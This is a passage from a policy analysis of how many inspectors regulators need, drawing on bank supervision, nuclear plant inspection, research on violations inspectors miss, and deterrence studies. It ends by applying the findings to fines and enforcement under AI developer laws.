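Silicon Valley Bank shows the weakness of relying on letters. The bank, a Californian lender to technology companies, failed in March 2023 after customers withdrew $42 billion in one day. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, was one of its supervisors and published a review of its own conduct the next month. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times the average for similar banks. In 2021 examiners had already criticised how it managed liquidity, meaning its ability to repay depositors on demand.

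The review concluded that supervisors underestimated the bank's problems as it grew and did too little to make it fix the problems they found. In its review of the failure, the GAO also criticised regulators for not escalating in time. Staffing may have contributed, since the Federal Reserve's supervisory headcount fell by 3% between 2016 and 2022 while the banking sector's assets grew by 37%. But examiners had visited the bank and detected many of its weaknesses, so more inspections alone would not have saved it. A staffing estimate based only on visits leaves out the time needed to check that firms correct their faults and to take action against those that don't.

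Bank supervisors have been losing staff since 2025. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many smaller banks, shrank from more than 6,300 employees at the end of 2024 to just over 5,000 a year later, according to American Banker's *FDIC staff reductions raise watchdog concerns*. The OCC offered buyouts in June 2026 ahead of a new round of job cuts, according to Bloomberg Law's *OCC Preparing for New Round of Job Cuts as Top Officials Depart* (2026). It has signalled a cut of almost one-third, and some teams are losing well over two-thirds of their staff, according to Risk.net's *How staff exodus could leave the OCC high and dry*. Losing a third of its 2025 examiners would leave the OCC with about 1,400.

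Supervisors have also narrowed what examiners do. The OCC has dropped the fixed examination requirements that its own policy set for community banks. Price (2026) reported for Reuters that, under new principles, Federal Reserve staff must stop "horizontal reviews" of large banks unless the Fed's leadership considers them critical. These reviews examine the same issue across a group of similar banks. Banks complained that they were fishing expeditions, but comparing similar firms is also a good way to notice when one is unusually weak.

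### Nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) started its resident inspector programme in 1978, the year before the Three Mile Island accident. Each plant has at least two resident inspectors, who typically live nearby. They visit the control room, read the operators' logs, watch tests and repairs, ask employees about safety concerns, and check that the plant has fixed earlier problems. If something goes wrong, they give the agency its first assessment. In December 2022 the NRC had about 150 resident inspectors, including some at nuclear fuel factories and construction sites.

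An inspector who works at one plant for years may become too friendly with its staff. The NRC therefore moves resident inspectors after seven years at most, discourages them from socialising with plant employees, and requires them to disclose any earlier relationships with staff. Regional inspectors also visit each plant, alone or in teams, to examine specialised subjects such as engineering and radiation protection.

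The "baseline" programme is the minimum inspection that every site receives. In 2000 it took 2,165 hours of direct inspection per site per year, according to the NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026). In February 2026 the agency's staff proposed reducing the current total by 38%:

| Area | Current hours per site per year | Proposed hours |
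|---|---|---|
| Reactor safety | 1,145 | 797 |
| Emergency preparedness | 144 | 63 |
| Radiation protection | 115 | 71 |
| Security | 287 | 149 |
| Problem correction, performance data and events | 327 | 165 |
| **Total** | **2,018** | **1,245** |

The commissioners approved the plan in March, with changes set out in the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026). They kept a team inspection of how plants find and correct problems, which the staff had wanted to abolish, but reduced it to once every three years. They also moved a 175-hour engineering inspection from every year to every three years. Compared with the staff's plan, the first change adds about 35 hours a year and the second removes about 117, according to an NRC presentation. The total would be about 1,165 hours, 42% below the current level, unless the NRC spends the freed time on other oversight. The agency's announcement (NRC, 2026)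 still gives the reduction as 38%.

Direct inspection is less than half of the work. NRC figures from about 2012 show a total effort of 6,612 hours per site per year:

| Activity | Share of total effort |
|---|---|
| Direct inspection | 40% |
| Preparation and documentation | 29% |
| Travel, enforcement support and other activities | 18% |
| Keeping up with the plant's daily status | 11% |
| Assessing the plant's performance | 2% |

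An NRC working group counted one full-time equivalent as 1,500 inspection hours a year, according to ExchangeMonitor's *RadWaste Monitor Vol. 13 No. 2*. At that rate, the 6,612 hours spent on each site equal about 4.4 staff-years. Two resident inspectors would supply 3,000 of those hours, so other staff supplied more than half.

Direct inspection is only part of the work, so a large cut in inspection hours saves few staff. The NRC's budget request for fiscal 2027 reduces its reactor oversight staff by only 8%, from 485 full-time equivalents to 445, of which 280 would inspect the 95 operating reactors. Oversight would cost $129 million, or almost $1.4 million per reactor, more than six times what FSIS spends per meat plant. Keeping inspectors at a site also requires spare staff. In 2025, seven of the resident offices fell below 90% staffed, according to the NRC's *Summary of Reactor Oversight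 Process Self-Assessment Activities in Calendar Year 2025* (2026).

The NRC justifies the reduction by the industry's record. Over 25 years, the annual number of "precursors", meaning events or faults that raise the risk of a serious accident, fell by about 60%. Since 2020, plants have had about half as many emergency shutdowns per year as in the early 2000s. For 2025, the NRC put 90 of the 95 reactors in its top performance category, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*. The shutdown figures are better evidence than a low hit rate, because an emergency shutdown happens whether or not an inspector is watching, but they don't show how much of the improvement depended on inspection.

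The NRC's staff had good reason to give less weight to minor findings, because their number fell partly as a result of changes in how inspectors recorded problems. Minor problems revealed by equipment failures fell by 25% to 50% over 20 years. Those found by inspectors fell much more steeply between 2015 and 2020, after the NRC had trained inspectors to be more consistent in applying its threshold for recording a problem. The pandemic also reduced inspections in 2020. The 2026 changes raise the threshold again, so a fault that reduces a safety margin but leaves the equipment working will usually be too minor to document. The number of findings will probably fall again, even if the plants stay the same.

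The review also compared daily inspection with occasional team visits. Over ten years, inspectors recorded 972 findings about how plants identify and correct problems. Only 12 were significant enough for a "white" rating, one step above the lowest. All 12 came from routine inspection or from following up selected problems, and none from the special team that visited every two years. This favours a permanent presence, although the team had much less time at each plant to find problems.

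### Staff-years per firm or site

The table below compares these regulators with the food, medicine and workplace agencies, counting each full-time employee as one staff-year. The SEC and PCAOB rows rely on estimates. The OCC and PCAOB each cost about $440,000 per employee, and at that rate the SEC's examinations budget would pay for about 1,060 people. Those SEC staff also examine broker-dealers, so the SEC figure is probably too high. The PCAOB total of 660 audit firms assumes that it inspects six firms every year and the rest every three years.

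| Regulator and what it inspects | Firms or sites | Staff counted | Staff-years per firm or site |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSHA, workplaces | 5.8 million | 618 inspectors | 0.0001 |
| FDA, US food plants | 75,000 | 432 investigators | 0.006 |
| FDA, medicine factories | 5,953 | 210 investigators | 0.04 |
| SEC, investment advisers | 16,600 | 1,060 examinations staff | 0.06 |
| MSHA, mines | 12,568 | 1,213 enforcement staff | 0.1 |
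| PCAOB, audit firms | 660 | 500 inspectors | 0.8 |
| FSIS, meat, poultry and egg plants | 7,100 | 7,259 field staff | 1 |
| OCC, all institutions | 1,010 | 2,070 examiners | 2 |
| NRC, reactors | 95 | 280 inspection staff | 3 |
| OCC, banks above $10 billion | 54 | 1,115 examiners, if each smaller institution takes one | About 20 |

The ratio is generally higher where there are fewer firms and a failure would do more harm. Meat plants are an exception. They outnumber medicine factories but have about 29 times as many staff per site, because the law requires inspectors to examine every carcass. The ratio is not adjusted for size. A large bank with 20 examiners may get less attention per dollar of assets than a small bank with one.

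Inspectorates have a few hundred or a few thousand staff, but the number of sites they cover varies much more, which explains much of the difference in their ratios of staff to sites. OSHA has about 61,000 times as many workplaces to inspect as the NRC has reactors, but only about twice as many inspectors. The ratios therefore reflect what governments have been willing to pay for, which may be more or less than the work requires.

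The OCC gets most of its money from fees on banks, the NRC recovers most of its budget from the companies it licenses, and the PCAOB charges public companies and broker-dealers. These fees make a high ratio easier to afford, but all three agencies have still faced cuts. In 2025 the OCC lowered its fees by 22% to 30%, less than a year before it offered staff the latest buyouts.

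## How much of what is wrong does an inspection find?

Inspectors often miss violations at the sites they visit. Researchers can estimate how much inspectors miss by comparing them with one another or by checking the same cases again with better information. Some of the clearest estimates come from US tax audits in the 1980s, in which examiners found roughly half of the unreported taxable income.

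### Why official records understate violations

A violation enters the official record only if an inspector notices it, recognises it as a violation and writes it up. At the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, the owner's staff saw evidence of a leak but misread it. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Inspections* includes a photograph from spring 2000 of rusty streams running down the lid of the reactor vessel. The owner assumed that water was leaking onto the lid from above, and restarted the reactor. In 2002 workers found a football-sized hole in the lid, where cooling water was leaking out from inside. A government inspector could have made the same mistake.

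Inspectors may also recognise a violation and leave it out of the record. Project On Government Oversight's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996) cites a 1993 report by the NRC's inspector general in which inspectors complained of pressure not to find violations. A formal change of threshold, like the one the NRC made in 2026, also keeps violations out of the record.

Hit rates also don't show how many of a site's faults an inspector missed. An inspector who finds two of five faults correctly marks the site as non-compliant but misses the other three.

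### Detection-controlled estimation

The economist Jonathan Feinstein developed a statistical method for estimating what inspectors miss. *The Safety Regulation of U.S. Nuclear Power Plants* (Feinstein 1989) applied it to NRC inspections, and *Detection Controlled Estimation* (Feinstein 1990) extended the work to OSHA's workplace inspections.

The method uses two equations. One gives the probability p that a site is in violation, based on features of the site such as its size or age. The other gives the sensitivity s, based on features of the visit and the inspector, and can include a separate term for each inspector with enough cases.

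An inspection records a violation only if the site has one and the inspector finds it. If inspectors never report a violation that isn't there, then:

**Chance of a recorded violation = p × s**

A clean report can mean either that the site was in order or that the inspector missed something:

**Chance of a clean report = (1 − p) + p × (1 − s)**

Feinstein fits both equations by maximum likelihood, which means a computer searches for the versions that make the actual pattern of violations and clean reports most probable. A simpler analysis would treat every site with a clean report as compliant, which assumes that s is 100%.

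It is hard to tell whether violations are rare or inspectors are missing them. If inspectors record violations at 30% of sites, they could be catching every violation, or 60% of sites could have violations that inspectors detect only half the time. Differences between inspectors help to show which is more likely. Suppose an agency assigns Anna and Ben at random to similar plants, and Anna records a violation at 40% of hers and Ben at 20% of his. Because the plants are alike, Ben must be detecting violations about half as often as Anna.

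This comparison gives the two inspectors' relative sensitivity but not the true violation rate. If Anna finds every violation, 40% of plants are in violation and Ben's sensitivity is 50%. If she finds 80% of violations, the true rate is 50% and Ben's sensitivity is 40%. Feinstein's models estimate the absolute levels partly by assuming a mathematical form for the two equations. In effect, they measure all other inspectors against the most successful ones. He shows that if both probabilities are exponential functions, only the product of p and s can be estimated, and no amount of data can separate the two.

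### Nuclear plants and tax returns

Feinstein studied more than 1,000 NRC inspections of nuclear plants. His models predict how many violations occur in each inspection period and allow for the possibility that a violation found in one inspection was missed in the previous one. He found that detection varied substantially between NRC inspectors, and later found the same at OSHA. A plant may therefore have a long list of violations just because its inspector was better at finding them. Resident inspectors make it harder to separate a plant's compliance from its inspectors' skill, because the same few people produce much of the plant's record for years.

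He also examined how undetected violations relate to "abnormal occurrences" at the plants, which, like emergency shutdowns, usually come to light without an inspector.

Feinstein's study of tax, *An Econometric Analysis of Income Tax Evasion and Its Detection* (1991), gives firmer numbers. He used 2,267 tax returns from 1982 and 3,050 from 1985 that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had audited to measure compliance, and weighted them to represent American taxpayers. Examiners found under-reporting on about two-thirds of the returns. Feinstein changed the detection equation so that an examiner could find none, some or all of the missing income. For each year he estimated separate detection rates for the 43 examiners who had handled at least 15 of the returns.

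The average examiner found about 50% of the unreported income in both 1982 and 1985. To estimate the total, Feinstein multiplied the amount found by 1.94 for 1982 and 1.96 for 1985, with a plausible range of about 1.6 to 2.4. Examiners differed widely in the share they found, even after he allowed for the kinds of taxpayer they examined. Senior examiners did not consistently find more. In 1982 they found 37% and the others 50%, while in 1985 they found 52% and the others 34%.

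The IRS had already made its own estimate by a different method. In 1976 it audited a set of returns as usual, then gave some of them to examiners who had records about the taxpayers that auditors did not normally see. These examiners found a considerable amount that the first audits had missed. Using that study and several smaller ones, the IRS put the tax gap for people who filed returns at $46.2 billion in 1982, close to Feinstein's figure of $47 billion. The agreement is reassuring because the methods have little in common, although both could have missed the same well-hidden income.

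Feinstein warned that the overall level of detection is much harder to estimate than the differences between examiners, and his own estimates changed with the model he used. When he allowed for examiners finding more on the returns with the most evasion, the range of detection rates across examiners narrowed to 40% to 70%. Another version found slightly lower detection for exaggerated deductions than for hidden income, even though deductions leave a paper trail and should be easier to check. The rate for the "best" examiners varied from about 75% to over 90% across models. "About half" is a reasonable summary of his results, but it applies to one kind of violation and one kind of audit.

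### Why some inspectors find more than others

Later studies looked for the causes of these differences. Macher, Mayo and Nickerson (2011) studied FDA inspections in *Regulator Heterogeneity and Endogenous Efforts to Close the Information Asymmetry Gap*. What appears to be an earlier draft, *Exploring the Information Asymmetry Gap*, covers 14,162 inspections of 3,753 medicine factories by 783 investigators from 1990 to 2003. They estimated how much the choice of investigator changed the chance of "official action indicated", the most serious of the FDA's three outcomes, after allowing for the products, the factory, the reason for the visit and the result of the previous visit.

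About 18% of the investigators who could be assessed separately differed significantly from the average. An inspection by one of these investigators raised the chance of the most serious outcome by 17 percentage points on average, and the most extreme investigator raised it by 44 points.

Recent practice seemed to matter. Compared with investigators who had made five inspections in the previous 12 months, those who had made ten were 20 points more likely to reach the most serious outcome, and those who had made 15 were 24 points more likely. Inspections made in the year before that brought no such increase, which suggests that the skill fades. Macher and colleagues point out that investigators going easy on firms in the hope of a job in the industry would not explain why recent experience makes them stricter.

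Training had mixed effects. Investigators who had taken a course on sterilisation were 26 points more likely to reach the most serious outcome, while those who had taken one on active ingredients were 33 points less likely. The second result doesn't necessarily mean the course made them worse, because someone well informed may dismiss an oddity that would alarm a novice.

The directions of these effects are more believable than their sizes. In fiscal 2025, 18% of FDA's drug inspections ended in official action, and a rate near that can't fall by 33 percentage points. The study also has no separate equation for detection. It compares investigators at similar factories, and in one version at the same factories, so it can show that they reach different results but not how many violations all of them miss.

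Better tools can help the same staff detect more violations. Florida gave its restaurant inspectors a handheld device that reminded them of about 1,000 possible violations. Lee and Jin's *Inspection Technology, Detection and Compliance* analysed inspections from July 2003 to June 2009 and found that the device led to 11% more detected violations. Inspectors had therefore been leaving out some violations that they were able to find. The 11% is a minimum for what they had missed, because a reminder doesn't help inspectors find faults they can't see or don't understand.

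Even the same inspector is inconsistent from one visit to the next. *Assessing the Quality of Quality Assessment* (Ibanez and Toffel, 2017) used thousands of food-safety inspections to test whether results depend on the time of day and on the place the inspector visited before. According to The Counter's *Oh rats! Food safety inspectors are more lenient toward restaurants*, inspectors cited 3.2% fewer violations with each successive inspection of the day, and 5.1% fewer on visits that threatened to prolong their shift. At the 3.2% rate, the fourth restaurant of the day would receive about 9% fewer citations than if it had been the first. Later inspections are common enough for this to matter, as Ibanez and Toffel's *Online Supplement to How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment* lists 5,328 first inspections of the day and 3,618 second ones.

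The published article, *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, also reports that inspectors cite more violations after visiting a place with poor or worsening compliance. Inspectors probably miss or skip things when they are tired or want to go home. It is less clear whether seeing a filthy kitchen makes an inspector more alert or unfairly harsh at the next restaurant.

### How much corporate fraud comes to light

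Fraud is harder to find than a dirty kitchen because the people responsible are trying to hide it. In *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2024), Dyck, Morse and Zingales estimated the share of fraud that goes undetected by studying what happened after the audit firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, following the failure of its client Enron, an energy company. Andersen's other clients had to find new auditors and came under much closer scrutiny, so any fraud already under way was more likely to emerge.

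The three economists compared these companies with the clients of other auditors and estimated that only about a third of corporate frauds come to light in normal times. They also estimated that about 10% of large US public companies commit securities fraud in an average year, with a range of 7% to 14%.

If close scrutiny exposes three times as many frauds as ordinary scrutiny, ordinary scrutiny finds at most a third of them. The share is lower if the new auditors also missed some frauds. But the comparison works only if Andersen's clients had been no more fraudulent than other companies.

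This one-third includes frauds that employees, journalists, investors or regulators exposed, so it does not measure the share that an inspection alone would find. It suggests that deliberate concealment can defeat several kinds of checking at once, including annual audits, though companies pay for their own audits.

### Correcting a hit rate

An agency that knows its sensitivity can correct its hit rate. If inspectors choose sites at random and never report a violation that isn't there, then:

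**True violation rate = hit rate ÷ sensitivity**

Suppose inspectors visit 1,000 random sites and record violations at 300, and the sensitivity is 60%. Then 500 sites, or half, are in violation (300 ÷ 0.6), and inspectors miss 200 of them. Those 200 are among the 700 sites with clean reports, so a site with a clean report still has a 29% chance of being in violation.

The result depends heavily on the sensitivity:

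| Sensitivity | True violation rate if 30% of visits record one | Share of clean reports that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30% | 0% |
| 80% | 38% | 11% |
| 60% | 50% | 29% |
| 50% | 60% | 43% |
| 40% | 75% | 64% |

Sensitivity can't be below 30% in this example, because more than 100% of sites would then have to be in violation.

False alarms lower the estimate. If inspectors also report a violation at 5% of the sites that have none, the agency must subtract 5 points from both the hit rate and the sensitivity before dividing. The true rate is then 25% ÷ 55%, or about 45%. Feinstein's tax model assumes no false alarms. If some inspectors record more violations because they are too strict, his method will attribute the extra violations to skill and overestimate how much their colleagues miss.

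When an agency targets its visits, the correction applies only to the sites it visited. The correction also raises the limits of 4% and 18% on the share of medicine factories with serious deficiencies. If FDA's investigators had a sensitivity of 60%, those limits would rise to about 7% and 30%. Nobody has published FDA's actual sensitivity, so the 60% is only an illustration.

### Violations that no inspector recognises

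All of these methods depend on somebody finding the violation. Detection-controlled estimation compares ordinary inspectors with the best ones. If even the best inspectors never recognise a certain kind of violation, the data look the same as if no such violation had occurred. Doubling the recorded number doesn't correct for this, because the recorded number is zero.

Re-inspection has the same weakness if the second inspector uses the same methods as the first. Suppose a second team finds violations at 50 sites, and the first team had caught 30 of them. The first team's sensitivity appears to be 60%. But if another 50 sites had violations that neither team could recognise, the true figure is 30%. The IRS partly avoided this problem in 1976 by giving the second group of examiners new information. Andersen's former clients also had new auditors, who had not approved the old accounts.

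Comparisons between inspectors can also mislead if managers send their best people to the worst sites. Inspectors at those sites would find more problems even if they were no better than their colleagues, and a weak inspector sent to easy sites would look even weaker. Assigning inspectors to sites at random solves this. It is easy if an agency's inspectors are interchangeable, but much harder where only one or two people understand a particular technology.

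### Better inspectors or more visits?

An agency that inspects at random can find more violations by raising its coverage or its sensitivity, and a given percentage increase in either has the same effect. At a sensitivity of 50%, the invented inspectorate's 31 inspectors find 25% of violations with 500 visits a year. Raising the sensitivity to 60% would increase this to 30%. Reaching 30% through coverage instead would require 600 visits a year and six more inspectors, so training or equipment that raised sensitivity to 60% would be the better purchase if it cost less than those inspectors. An 11% gain like the one in Florida would be equivalent to adding between three and four inspectors.

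Sending a second inspector on the same visit also raises sensitivity. If each inspector independently notices a violation half the time, at least one will notice it 75% of the time, so the number of violations found rises by half. In general, if each inspector has a sensitivity of s, the second raises the number found by a fraction of 1 − s. Adding a second inspector is therefore better value than visiting new sites if the extra cost is less than 1 − s times the cost of a normal visit.

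On the 14-hour Scottish food visits, a second inspector who shared the preparation and paperwork would add only the four hours of travel and time on site, or 29%. This could raise the number of violations found by up to 50%, while spending the same hours on new sites would raise it by only 29%. If the second inspector needed as much preparation as the first, it would be better to visit new sites for as long as any were left.

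Regulators that already visit every site can find more problems only by repeating inspections or improving them. A second inspector with a different specialism, or with access to records the first never saw, is more likely to find missed problems than the same inspector returning.

The FDA and restaurant studies suggest that inspections may find somewhat less when staff who mostly do other work inspect too rarely to stay in practice, or when inspectors make too many visits in a shift to stay alert. Hiring more part-time inspectors or raising daily quotas could therefore increase coverage but reduce what each visit finds.

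Measuring sensitivity also takes staff. To estimate a sensitivity of about 50% to within ten percentage points, with 95% confidence, an agency needs about 96 known violations to test its inspectors against. If 30% of sites are in violation, it would have to re-inspect about 320 randomly chosen sites to find that many, even if the second inspection missed nothing. At 80 hours per site, the invented inspectorate would need nearly 20 staff-years, which is about four inspectors, or one-eighth of the total, working for five years.

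## How often must inspectors come for firms to obey?

Most inspectorates visit too few firms to correct violations one at a time, so they rely on general deterrence, in which firms obey because an inspector might come. A visit may also make the inspected firm more likely to obey afterward, which economists call specific deterrence. How often inspectors must come depends on the strength of both effects, and on what a firm gains by breaking a rule and loses if it is caught.

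### The deterrence condition

The standard theory comes from the economist Gary Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968. Becker assumes that people break the law when they expect to do better that way than by spending their time and money on something else. A firm that cares only about money, and is indifferent to risk, will therefore obey a rule if:

**Probability of a penalty × size of the penalty > gain from the violation**

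To deter violations, the penalty must be more than 20 times the gain if 5% of violations lead to a penalty, and more than twice the gain if half do.

This version assumes that a firm keeps its gain when it is caught. Watson (2025), in *Heterogeneous Effects of Regulatory Enforcement*, models inspectors who make the firm fix the problem as well as pay a penalty. The penalty then has to exceed (1 − p) ÷ p times the net cost of complying, where p is the probability of a penalty. If p is 5%, that is 19 times the cost, compared with 20 times when the firm keeps its gain. If p is 50%, the penalty has to exceed only the cost itself, compared with twice the cost. Forcing firms to fix violations therefore adds most to deterrence where inspectors catch a large share of them.

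The probability in Becker's theory is the chance of conviction, which is lower than the chance of detection. If inspectors find half of all violations but the agency penalises only one in five of those, the probability is 10%, and the penalty must be more than ten times the gain to deter the firm. At FDA and the OCC, where formal sanctions are uncommon, the chance of a penalty could be much lower than the chance of detection.

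The weaker the penalty, the more likely detection must be for firms to obey. The economist Anna Stansbury calculated that a typical firm would have to expect a 48% to 83% chance of being caught by the Labor Department for complying with the US minimum wage to make financial sense, according to MIT Sloan. These thresholds imply that a firm that is caught pays only about $1.20 to $2.10 in total for each dollar of wages it withheld.

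Inspectors and courts cost money, while a larger fine costs the government almost nothing. Halving the probability of punishment and doubling the fine leaves the expected penalty unchanged, so if offenders are indifferent to risk, the theory recommends a tiny chance of an enormous fine. But offenders who enjoy risk respond more to the probability than to the fine, and Becker cites evidence that this was true of serious crimes in the United States. A firm also can't pay more than it owns. Watson points out that where it is unclear what counts as compliance, exorbitant fines can also deter firms from useful activity.

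### What AI fines would deter

California's and New York's laws on frontier developers cap the fine for a first violation at $1 million, while the European Union can fine providers of general-purpose AI models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. For a hypothetical developer with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum EU fine would be $600 million. The table shows the largest gain that each fine would deter if the regulator always imposed the maximum.

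| Chance that a violation leads to a penalty | $1 million fine | $600 million fine |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $50,000 | $30 million |
| 10% | $100,000 | $60 million |
| 50% | $500,000 | $300 million |
| 100% | $1 million | $600 million |

Suppose the developer could gain $40 million by skipping a required safety test and releasing a model four weeks earlier, at $10 million of extra profit a week. The $1 million fine would not deter it even if inspectors caught every violation, so hiring more inspectors would not help. The $600 million fine would deter it if the chance of a penalty were above 7%. However, regulators rarely impose the maximum, and if the fine were a tenth of that, the chance would have to be above 67%.

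A $1 million cap on fines may still be enough to enforce duties that cost little. If a firm would save $100,000 by not preparing a report, a 10% chance of the full fine is about enough to make it comply. An inspectorate large enough to enforce paperwork could therefore be far too small to enforce a costly delay.

Fines are only part of what a firm can lose. Victims may sue, customers may leave, and a regulator may halt sales of the product or bar the firm from a market. If the invented developer also had to withdraw its model for eight weeks, it would lose $80 million in profit on top of the $1 million fine, and a 50% chance of being caught would be enough to deter it. Meat plants are the extreme case, since they can't operate without their inspectors.

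Damage to a firm's reputation can also cost more than the fine. Watson estimates that plants with OSHA fines above $100 per worker had to pay new employees 4.4% more. According to Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy, a former head of OSHA recalled company lawyers telling him their clients feared an OSHA press release more than a fine. One flavouring manufacturer lost Starbucks as a customer a week after such a release.

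These losses count as part of the penalty in the formula. They still depend on somebody discovering the violation, and loss of reputation also depends on the public hearing about it.

### What a visit does to the firm visited

Field studies find that OSHA's inspections reduce injuries, although by the formula OSHA should hardly affect employers. An average employer with one serious violation has an expected penalty of about $24 a year.

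Inspectors often go where there has just been an accident, and injury rates usually fall after a spike whether or not anyone visits, so simply comparing inspected and uninspected workplaces would be misleading. California's workplace-safety agency avoided this problem between 1996 and 2006 by choosing some of its inspections at random within dangerous industries. David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared 409 of the chosen firms with 409 similar firms in the same industries and regions. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine 2012), presented to Congress, reports that injuries fell by 9.4% and the cost of injury claims by 26%. The three economists found no significant effect on jobs, sales or firms' survival.

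The economists counted injuries from insurance claims rather than from firms' own injury logs, because inspectors often make firms keep fuller logs, which can make a safer workplace look more dangerous. The study's main weakness is its comparison group. The economists did not know which firms had been in the draw for inspection but were not picked, so they had to find similar firms themselves. For this reason, the US Department of Labor's review rates the study's causal evidence as moderate.

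The reduction in injuries lasted for at least five years, the longest period the economists studied. If visits to other kinds of firm have such lasting effects, an agency may gain more by visiting new firms than by returning to the same ones every year. But the study did not compare different intervals between visits.

*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) uses random selection to measure the effect of inspections. Each year from 2001 to 2010, federal OSHA listed workplaces with high injury rates. When a local office could not visit every workplace on its list, software picked some at random. The paper estimates that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a 9% reduction.

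Arnold Ventures, which funded the research, reports a more cautious result. In the analysis the researchers had committed to in advance, workplaces picked for inspection had 3% fewer serious injuries than the others over about four years. If inspections had no effect, a difference that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time, which narrowly misses the usual 5% standard. Part of the gap between 3% and 9% arises because some workplaces that were picked were not inspected, and some that were not picked were. By the end of the third following year, 78% of the workplaces picked had been inspected under the programme, as had 24% of the others, according to Johnson and colleagues' online appendix. Dividing the 3% by this 54-percentage-point difference gives a reduction of roughly 6% per inspected workplace.

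The inspections look like good value even on the cautious figures. Each cost OSHA about $3,400, which is about $1,400 per serious injury prevented if an inspection prevents 2.4 injuries, or about $4,300 if it prevents the 0.8 that Arnold Ventures reports. *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety* (2019) used a different method, comparing workplaces just above and just below the injury rate that put them on OSHA's list, and also found that inspections reduced serious injuries.

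These studies don't measure how uninspected firms respond to the threat of a visit. If the threat made every employer a little more careful, the comparison firms would be safer too, and the studies would underestimate the inspectorate's effect.

### Why doubling inspections did little in Gujarat

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports a more discouraging result from an experiment with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. The regulator doubled the rate of inspection at a randomly chosen group of industrial plants, and it had to assign the extra visits at random. These plants complied with pollution limits only slightly more than the others.

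The main explanation is that the extra visits went to the wrong plants. When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year and might visit those it expected to be dirtiest ten times. The extra visits were assigned at random and found fewer extreme polluters. Using a model fitted to the experiment, the researchers estimate that the regulator's chosen inspections reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones would have. On that estimate, an agency would need 30 inspectors making random visits to reduce pollution as much as ten who choose their targets.

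The American inspections were also random, but only among workplaces with a known problem. California drew from dangerous industries, and federal OSHA drew from workplaces with several times the average injury rate. Inspectors were therefore likely to find something worth fixing. In Gujarat, the plants with the most to fix were already receiving many visits.

Deterrence also depends on whether inspections lead to fines. Johnson (2017), an early version of *Regulation by Shaming*, cites a study by Shimshack and Ward, which found that US environmental inspections that led to a fine substantially reduced violations across the whole state, while those without a fine had no detectable effect. Doubling the number of visits will not double deterrence if the additional visits rarely lead to a fine.

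Another likely difference is whether compliance benefits the firm. In the California study, the average firm's injury claims fell by about $6,600 a year, which is more than OSHA's average fine for a serious violation. A factory saves little by cutting pollution that harms its neighbours, so it has less reason to keep up the improvement once the inspector leaves.

Watson provides some evidence that firms overlook safety improvements that would pay for themselves. He compared plants that OSHA had fined after surprise inspections with similar plants that it had inspected but not fined. Plants with fines below $100 per worker later employed about 5% more people than the unfined plants and were half as likely to close. Those with higher fines employed about 1% fewer people and were 70% more likely to close. He argues that low fines tend to go with cheap fixes whose benefits managers had underestimated,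 such as washing clothes contaminated with lead, while high fines tend to go with expensive ones, such as filtering a toxic solvent out of the air. The matching may have missed some differences between fined and unfined plants, so this evidence is weaker than evidence from random assignment.

### Choosing whom to visit

Gujarat's regulator chose its targets better than chance, but Duflo and colleagues judged its information about pollution poor. OSHA could also have chosen better. Johnson and colleagues used machine learning to predict which of the listed workplaces would improve most after an inspection. Sending the same number of inspectors to those workplaces would have prevented up to twice as many injuries, and sending them to the workplaces with the most predicted injuries would have done nearly as well. Either approach would have been worth up to $850 million over the decade.

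OSHA had relied on past injury rates, but a workplace with a bad record may have had one unlucky year or have since fixed the problem. The Regulatory Review's *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (2024), a summary by the same three researchers, puts the potential gain at up to 16,000 fewer injured workers. These estimates come from simulations, because OSHA never used the method. But the gains were similar when the researchers predicted the results of later inspections using only data from earlier years, as OSHA would have had to do.

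Targeting has a drawback that these estimates leave out. A firm that knows it looks safe also knows that an inspection is unlikely, which weakens general deterrence. Firms may also learn to influence the prediction. OSHA's target lists depended on injuries that employers reported themselves, so an employer who wanted to avoid a visit had a reason to report fewer. OSHA countered this by auditing a random sample of the reports and imposing large fines for false ones. An AI regulator that chose its targets from developers' own incident reports would need similar checks.

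Keeping some inspections random addresses both problems, since no firm can then rule out a visit. Researchers also used random inspections to learn which visits work, and an agency needs the results of such inspections to correct its predictions.

### One press release, 210 inspections

The largest effect in this research came from publicity. In 2009 OSHA's head office told its regions to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to fines above a cutoff of $40,000 in most regions and $45,000 in the rest. OSHA sent the releases to local newspapers and trade publications but did not announce the cutoff. A workplace fined $41,000 was probably much like one fined $39,000, so comparing what happened near each shows the effect of the release.

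Johnson's *Regulation by Shaming* (2020) found that after OSHA issued a press release about one workplace's violations, other workplaces complied better and had fewer injuries. Violations fell by 73% at workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres, according to the American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020). OSHA would need 210 more inspections to achieve as much as one press release. At the 2025 rate of about 49 inspections per inspector, that is a year's work for about four inspectors.

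The figure of 210 is much less certain than the direction of the effect. Johnson's 2017 draft estimated at least 40 inspections, about ten months' work for one inspector. The number depends on how far the effect spreads and how much a normal inspection achieves. In Johnson's 2022 slides on the study, workplaces up to 50 kilometres away improved 75% as much as if OSHA had inspected each one.

Publicity also depends on an audience that can act on it. Workplaces improved in areas with strong unions, even if they weren't unionized, but did not improve where unions were weak. Johnson attributes this to employers' fear of what their workers would do with the news. The effect was also larger in areas with strong local newspapers. An AI regulator that publishes its findings can't assume the same multiplier, because the response would depend on whether customers, employees or investors cared about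 the violation and could punish the company for it.

Regulators still need inspectors to find a serious violation before they can issue a press release about it. But publicity makes each discovery do more to improve compliance, which gives a small inspectorate a reason to investigate a few cases thoroughly enough to publish them.

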